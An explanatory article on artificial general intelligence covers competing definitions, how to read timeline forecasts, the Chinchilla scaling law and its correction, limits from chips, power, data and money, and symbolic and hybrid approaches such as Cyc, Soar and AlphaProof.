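# Artificial general intelligence and human cognitive enhancement: routes and timelines

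## What counts as general intelligence in a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. "General" distinguishes it from older programs that could do only one task, such as playing chess, even if they did it better than a grandmaster. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Intelligence amplification is another way to increase intelligence. Instead of building machines, it raises people's mental performance with tools, drugs, genes or implants.

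The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, and that it became the title of a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. At that time the term belonged to a small group who disagreed with the rest of their field. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces how its meaning has drifted since. Many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

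### How developers make and use a model

Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic in which billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output. A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and it predicts the next token at every position. Wherever the true token got a low probability, an algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. That takes more than grammar, since nobody can reliably finish a sentence about an ice cube in a hot pan without knowing something about ice. The Google researcher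 Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues to Musser that next-word prediction is special because it is a narrow task that forces a system to learn a good deal about the world.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually follows. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis says he still sees plenty of room for improvement in pretraining, later training and this "thinking". All three use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI. Engineers usually count compute in floating-point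 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

"We train these systems, freeze them and put them out in the world," Hassabis said in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). A frozen model can use what is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, but its weights don't change, and each new session starts from the same place. With continual learning, a system would keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use, as people do. This would remove the split between training and use that *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes.

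An agent is a model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which then proposes the next one. Engineers call this software a harness, and it can greatly change a model's test score.

### Definitions of AGI

Hassabis has one of the most demanding definitions. The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him describing a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can". A system that lacks even one of these abilities fails, and he says current systems lack several, including continual learning and long-term planning. He also objects to what he calls jagged intelligence, where a model wins a gold medal at a mathematics Olympiad but makes mistakes in elementary arithmetic. His proposed "Einstein test" is to train a system only on knowledge up to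 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Almost no human could pass this test, which makes it an odd standard for a definition based on human abilities. The definition could mean the abilities of a typical person or those of the best person in each field, and the test suggests the latter.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that economists can measure work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system could be capable of a job for years before law or custom let it do that job. They also find it unclear whether the definition covers physical labor, since plumbing is economically valuable but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI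 now uses the term less than it did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer statement of principles that is more about the present than about a future AGI.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition its members can vote on, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. If a bookkeeper costs an employer $40 an hour, the system can cost up to $200 for the same amount of work. The word "every" makes this much stricter than OpenAI's "most", because a system that falls short in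 even one occupation does not qualify.

Morris and colleagues grade systems on generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do) and performance (how well they do them, compared with adults who have the relevant skill), rather than setting a single cutoff. They exclude physical tasks but require the ability to learn new tasks. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's performance threshold on most cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the percentiles for the upper levels.

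| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Rival definition that Morris and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who held that the language models of 2023 were already AGI |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's: the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | |
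| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

On this scale two people who argue over whether AGI exists may agree about every fact and simply have different levels in mind.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests machines as psychologists test people, on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists drew from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points in mathematics and in reading and writing, four in visual processing, and none in long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep new information from recent experience.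 As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two models, so its latest score is for a system that is now several generations old.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system with no lasting memory can still collect points for speed, even though one may doubt that it is generally intelligent at all. A model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, which makes it look close to AGI, although the definition requires 100%. The objection therefore weakens the score as a measure of progress but does not affect the threshold for AGI. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not combining scores. They propose ranking a system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, separately on each of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowledge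 and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

The definitions also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's explicitly requires it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether a system that performs only when a person prompts it would pass, and that would matter to a buyer who wants to replace an employee.

### Three events that a date can refer to

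Even after AGI is defined, asking when it will arrive combines several questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organization RAND, separates three events: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society measurably changes.

In the bookkeeping example, the capability exists once some system, perhaps only inside the company that built it, can turn a firm's receipts and bank records into correct monthly accounts, and chase a supplier for a missing invoice, as well as a good bookkeeper can. Wide use comes when accounting software includes the system and ordinary firms let it post entries, which requires auditors to accept the books and someone to settle who pays for mistakes. Society has changed when the effect shows up in statistics, such as the number of bookkeepers, their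 wages, or the output of the firms that used to employ them. A researcher who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 could both be right about bookkeeping, because they may be referring to different stages.

How long the gaps last is disputed. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and conclude that nobody should assume the historical delays will recur. LEAP's definition lies partway between the first two events, since a system on sale at a tolerable price has left the laboratory but may still have few customers.

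### How to read a forecast

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It may not be the most likely year. The range from 2039 to 2065 holds the middle half of the probability, so even a forecaster with perfect judgment would see about half of events fall outside ranges like this.

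The years also assume that the event happens before 2100, a condition that headlines tend to omit. The experts give that an 80% chance, so the overall chances are 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the forecast. On a straight line between those points, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These overall figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two separate questions, which need not come from the same people.

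Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, forecasts a much earlier date. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he puts a 50% chance on a publicly released model scoring above 95% on that test by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. A model can't score above 95% without long-term memory, so his forecast depends on a breakthrough there. It doesn't require AI to beat strong professionals in every desk job at a set price, as LEAP's does, and that difference must account for some of the 22 years between their medians. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which two ways of describing human-level AI produced medians 69 years apart. They also find that people who share a definition and the same data still disagree, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Other forecasters date narrower milestones,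 such as an Automated Coder (an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) or a Superhuman AI Researcher (one for which it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI).

A change in a forecaster's date for AGI is more informative when their definition stays the same. Hassabis says his definition has never changed. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and in 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That looks like a real change of expectation, though he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

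### Where systems stood in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps on this model, as the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

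AI systems have made startling progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test that gives a system unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. In the spring the test's creator, François Chollet, put even the top models below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use the second harness. The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing companies, though 99.9% seems a fair measure of what Astra can do. Burnell and colleagues argue for grading whole systems, but admit that this is a little like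 calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The foundation that runs the test does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules are much tidier than the real world.

Astra's results elsewhere are still uneven. The AGI Society lists its score as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it on September 10. Because the work was split between two systems, it would not show that either one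 is general, but if the proof holds, it would show that a company can have a capability internally before anyone outside can use it.

AGI has existed for several years by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but not by LEAP's, since a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to reconcile with beating strong professionals in every desk job. Hassabis still sees continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against that last remark, although a different model produced it.

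### The routes

The most direct route to more capable machines is scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more compute. Symbolic AI reasons by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Hybrid systems combine a neural network with such rules, a search procedure or a proof checker. Other researchers want machines to learn mainly from their own experience, often using a world model, which is a learned internal model that predicts how an environment will change. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI.

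The simplest proposal for enhancing people is drugs that improve attention, memory or wakefulness. Brain stimulation applies weak currents or magnetic fields to the brain, usually from outside the skull. Genetic selection would let parents choose among embryos by polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Computer aids do part of a person's thinking without altering the brain. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Whole brain emulation would run a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and is about as much a route to machine intelligence as to human enhancement.

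## Scaling up neural networks

Proponents of scaling claim that a large enough network, trained on enough varied data with enough compute, will acquire general ability without anyone programming each ability separately. Predicting text requires a network to learn something about the world, and larger networks predict it better. The claim attracted investment because this improvement is so regular. Engineers can train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and estimate how well a far more expensive model will predict text before paying for it.

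### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token. The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how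 large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The team tested the formula against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They trained Chinchilla, a new model with a quarter as many weights, on more than four times as much text. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per weight per token, so the two models needed about the same compute.

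| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^b) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss, adding E = 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The seemingly small difference means that the model typically gives the true next token a chance of one in 6.9 instead of one in 7.3. Chinchilla still beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and took less compute to run.

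Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model would have 5.5 times as many weights but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow a little over threefold. By that standard, Gopher and its contemporaries were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

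Later work supported the advice but corrected the published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors on a chart in the original paper. Refitting the formula to these points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, and rounding the constants for print had made the fit worse. The old constants imply that about 70 tokens per weight is best. The new ones are consistent with 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and about what two of their other methods gave. With the new constants, the losses in the example are 2.00 and 1.97, so Chinchilla still does better, but by half as much.

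Under the corrected formula, halving both of the shrinking terms takes about seven times the weights and seven times the text, or roughly fifty times the compute. Halving them again takes another fifty-fold increase in compute, and E stays the same.

Training on twenty tokens per weight minimizes the compute needed to reach a given loss, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models far past that ratio because a small model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. The formula is less reliable at these higher ratios. In the experiments of *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), models trained this way kept learning, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

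### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are irrelevant to any given skill. A model could become much better at long division while its loss hardly changed, because so little text consists of long division. A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden jump on a task. If a problem takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the answer, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of problems it solves from about 35% to about 90%.

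Researchers call abilities that appear abruptly as models grow "emergent". They have also found inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task, and grokking, where a network that has long since memorized its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. It scored almost 12 points higher in college physics, but only 32% to Gopher's 37% in college mathematics, and it also did slightly worse in formal logic. Short subject tests are noisy, but nobody could have predicted even the direction of these changes from the loss.

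Forecasters therefore extrapolate test scores as well. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* argues that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. Forecasters have nothing to extrapolate for tasks on which AI has made no progress. The report's example of such a task was autonomously proving a substantial new theorem, which AI systems were doing within about a year.

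### What developers scale now

Pretraining uses compute and data to produce the base model that later training builds on. The data now include images, video and text written by other models. Returns to pretraining fall along the curve described above, though better data can shift the curve. Developers no longer spend all their extra money on pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model.

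Most of that later training is reinforcement learning, which requires problems, a way to score answers and enough compute for many attempts, and makes a model better at reaching a goal over many steps. The gains have been large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the top score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

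In reinforcement learning, one attempt may run to thousands of tokens and earn a single score, so the model gets far less feedback per operation than in pretraining, where it gets feedback on every token. It also learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed, so developers have to keep finding problems of the right difficulty. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the more basic doubt that this training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. The new proofs of 2026 don't settle that, because a base model might already have the skills needed for a proof that nobody had written down. But they do suggest that any limit set by the base model's abilities is high.

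Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by having it write a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts and submit one. This improves the answer without changing the model's weights, so the extra compute is needed again for each new question. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 65% with ten attempts, 88% with twenty and a little over 98% with forty, so each doubling adds less. Extra attempts help only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the right one, and they don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

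Teams of agents are a newer way to use compute. Many copies of a model, each with its own context window, work on parts of a task while a harness or another copy divides the work and combines the results. A team can therefore complete a project too big for any single context window. But if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a hundred agents finish only about nine times faster than one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times faster. In July 2026 Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that difficulties in dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

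All four methods have continued to produce gains so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews a prediction from early 2025 that they would keep working through 2028, and finds it on track as of October 2026.

### How fast compute and efficiency grow

Since 2020, developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year, doubling it roughly every five months. Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 850 times as many as Chinchilla used. The cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year and the chips' performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together account for the roughly fivefold growth in compute. The recent part of this trend is uncertain because companies have published little about their models'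 compute since early 2025.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. For example, a method that reaches the same score with a third of the compute triples effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, effective compute would grow about 50-fold a year, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold based on Ho's estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates for algorithms, all of about three- or fourfold a year.

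Researchers dispute how much of this gain depends on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a less than tenfold gain, and adding further improvements from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold.

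In experiments comparing Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that gap continues to widen up to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers had reduced the compute needed 352-fold by then, the move from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On this account, much of what looked like steady invention came from two advances whose benefits grew as budgets rose. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

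If that is right, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But the evidence is thin. The largest model tested had 29 million weights, and Ho objects that the result depends on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Ho attributes more of the progress to data. Companies have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by stronger models, and training a small model on a large one's outputs can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This fits poorly with an explanation based on scale, and with the fivefold trend, which is an average since 2020.

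*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the measurements by Gundlach and colleagues but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for and found other improvements. The historical record offers no test of this, because compute never stayed constant.

### Chips, electricity, data and money

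Epoch AI's earlier study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looked at power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays within a training run, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or a little under four years of growth at the current rate. Later figures mostly support the estimate but leave little room for larger runs.

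The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow fivefold a year must therefore last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. In 2025 a single leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If run lengths stopped growing and that share doubled every year, one run would need every AI chip in the world by about the end of 2030. The chip supply therefore allows perhaps four more years of growth at the present rate, and probably fewer, because companies also need chips to serve customers.

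Electricity allows about three. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centers now approach one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power capacity of the largest one doubles every ten months. At that pace, a single site would pass 4 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 around the start of 2030, unless local opposition prevents it. Companies can also spread one run over several sites, as they already do.

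Text may run out sooner. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. *Slowdown After 2028* expects natural text to run out around 2027 to 2029, so human writing has perhaps one to three years left as the main source of training data. Epoch AI agrees that text may run short by 2030 but thinks images, video and synthetic data can fill the gap. Reinforcement learning also generates much of its own data. Generated data seems a fair answer to the shortage for mathematics and programming, but a weaker one for subjects where answers are hard to check.

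Money is the limit on scaling that is hardest to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The leading companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years.

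After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does, and fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up the economy by then. Without such a boom, there is perhaps enough money for two to four more years of growth at the current rate. Construction times add to the risk. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes very large data centers as multi-year projects, and investors may have to commit to the next one before they know what the last one earned.

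Training compute would keep growing even if spending stayed constant, because companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, estimating that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. The industry would then need 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release. How much that delays AGI depends on how far better methods make up for the missing compute, which is what Gundlach and colleagues' critics dispute.

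### The bitter lesson and the AAAI survey

The best-known historical argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but to the researchers' disappointment, simpler methods that used more compute later overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

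Sutton's bitter lesson favors methods that improve as compute grows, but it does not imply that the methods of any particular year are good enough. The Transformer was an invention, and by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, most of the measured gain at large scale came from it. Someone can accept the bitter lesson and still think that AGI needs another invention of that kind.

Many AI researchers seem to have doubted in early 2025 that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), and 475 people responded. Academics made up 67% of respondents and corporate researchers 19%. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in yielding AGI, 76% answered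 "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on (about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% may be a share of a smaller and more interested group than the full 475.

The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, but the survey question covered every current approach. The question set no date. It also didn't define "current", so a respondent might have considered only larger pretraining runs, or also the reasoning models that had appeared a few months before. The report's own panel of 24 researchers gave several reasons for doubt, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events.

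The survey looks less reliable after 2026. Todd describes a separate survey from December 2024 in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Such a large error is a reason to trust researchers less about what scaling can't do, although the two surveys had different respondents. The 76% could still be right about AGI, because AI still lacks continual learning. Much of the recent progress also came from reinforcement learning and agents, which some respondents may not have counted as scaling up existing methods.

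Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic AI would have to supply at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons at human level.

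## Symbolic systems and hybrids with neural networks

Symbolic AI dominated the field's first three decades. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Its proof of one theorem was shorter than theirs.

Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, turned the approach into a general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system stores symbols as physical patterns, such as charges in a memory chip, combines them into expressions, and uses procedures to make new expressions from old ones. Newell and Simon held that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that a machine could become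 generally intelligent by manipulating symbols (sufficiency), and that anything generally intelligent, including a person, must work that way (necessity).

Suppose a program stores four facts: the cup holds coffee, coffee is a liquid, the cup is open, and the cup is upside down. It also has a rule that if X holds Y, Y is a liquid, X is open and X is upside down, then Y falls out of X. The program searches for values of X and Y that turn every condition into a stored fact. It finds X = cup and Y = coffee, and adds the new fact that the coffee falls out of the cup, which other rules can use. A person can trace how the program reached its conclusion. The same rule also works for a bucket of paint.

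The conclusion is wrong if the cup is aboard a space station. A programmer can add that exception, but there are many others, and the program cannot detect one that nobody wrote down, a weakness researchers call brittleness.

### Cyc and Soar

The largest attempt to write down enough rules is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) report that about 50 people worked for four decades, or some 2,000 person-years, to spell out the tens of millions of pieces of common sense that people have. Cyc began with simple if-then rules and tables of properties, which could not easily express what one person believes about another's wishes. By the late 1980s it had a more expressive logical language, CycL. Cyc treats many rules as true only by default and files each one in a "microtheory", a context where it applies, so the rule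 about cups could belong to a context with gravity. Staff check every entry by hand for correctness, generality and placement.

Cyc had little influence on the rest of AI. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed ownership may be one reason, and adds that the knowledge base is now so vast that extracting anything useful takes many reasoning programs. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016), complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's abilities. That makes it hard to tell how far the method itself failed. Companies instead adopted knowledge graphs such as Google's, which mostly record relationships among real-world entities and, as *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource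 for AI* (2025) notes, leave out everyday common sense. Language models later learned much of that common sense from text, without anyone writing it as rules.

Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom first built in 1982, is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for a whole mind to which programmers add knowledge for particular tasks. It has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for rules, facts and past events. In each cycle, the rules that match working memory propose possible actions, called operators, and Soar uses the rules to choose one to apply. If the rules don't single one out, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a subgoal and works on it by trial and error, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar can store what it learns as a new rule, which *Cognitive Architectures for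 Language Agents* (2023) likens to a program updating its own source code.

Programmers have used Soar to control simulated agents and real robots. But as *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) points out, Soar agents come without general knowledge. A Soar robot that tidies a kitchen has only the knowledge its programmers gave it and what it has worked out from that, so Soar leaves unsolved the problem that Cyc was meant to solve.

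### Proposing and checking

In many hybrids, a neural network proposes all or part of an answer, and an explicit procedure tests it. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a network picks the right step half the time. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, the network needs only about 40 guesses on average. Real proofs are harder because a checker also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, so the system also needs a search procedure to decide which partial proofs to continue.

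Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. In *Lean*, its chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), emphasizes that users have to trust only a small core program, the kernel. He describes writing a proof as a little like playing a game in which the board shows the known facts and the remaining goals, and the player makes moves called tactics.

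*Lean (proof assistant)* gives a short example proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". The proof assumes "p and q", labeled h, and must show "q and p". The first tactic splits this goal into two smaller goals, q and p. The second proves q with the right half of h, and the third proves p with the left half. If a network proposed the left half for q, Lean would return an error, because that half proves p, not q.

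Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain the method:

1. A version of the Gemini language model translates about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslation is useful, because it is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.
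2. AlphaProof's network takes in the current goals and suggests tactics.
3. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a new set of goals. A search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, puts more effort into the promising branches.
4. When the search finds a proof, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked, so it can go on to harder statements.
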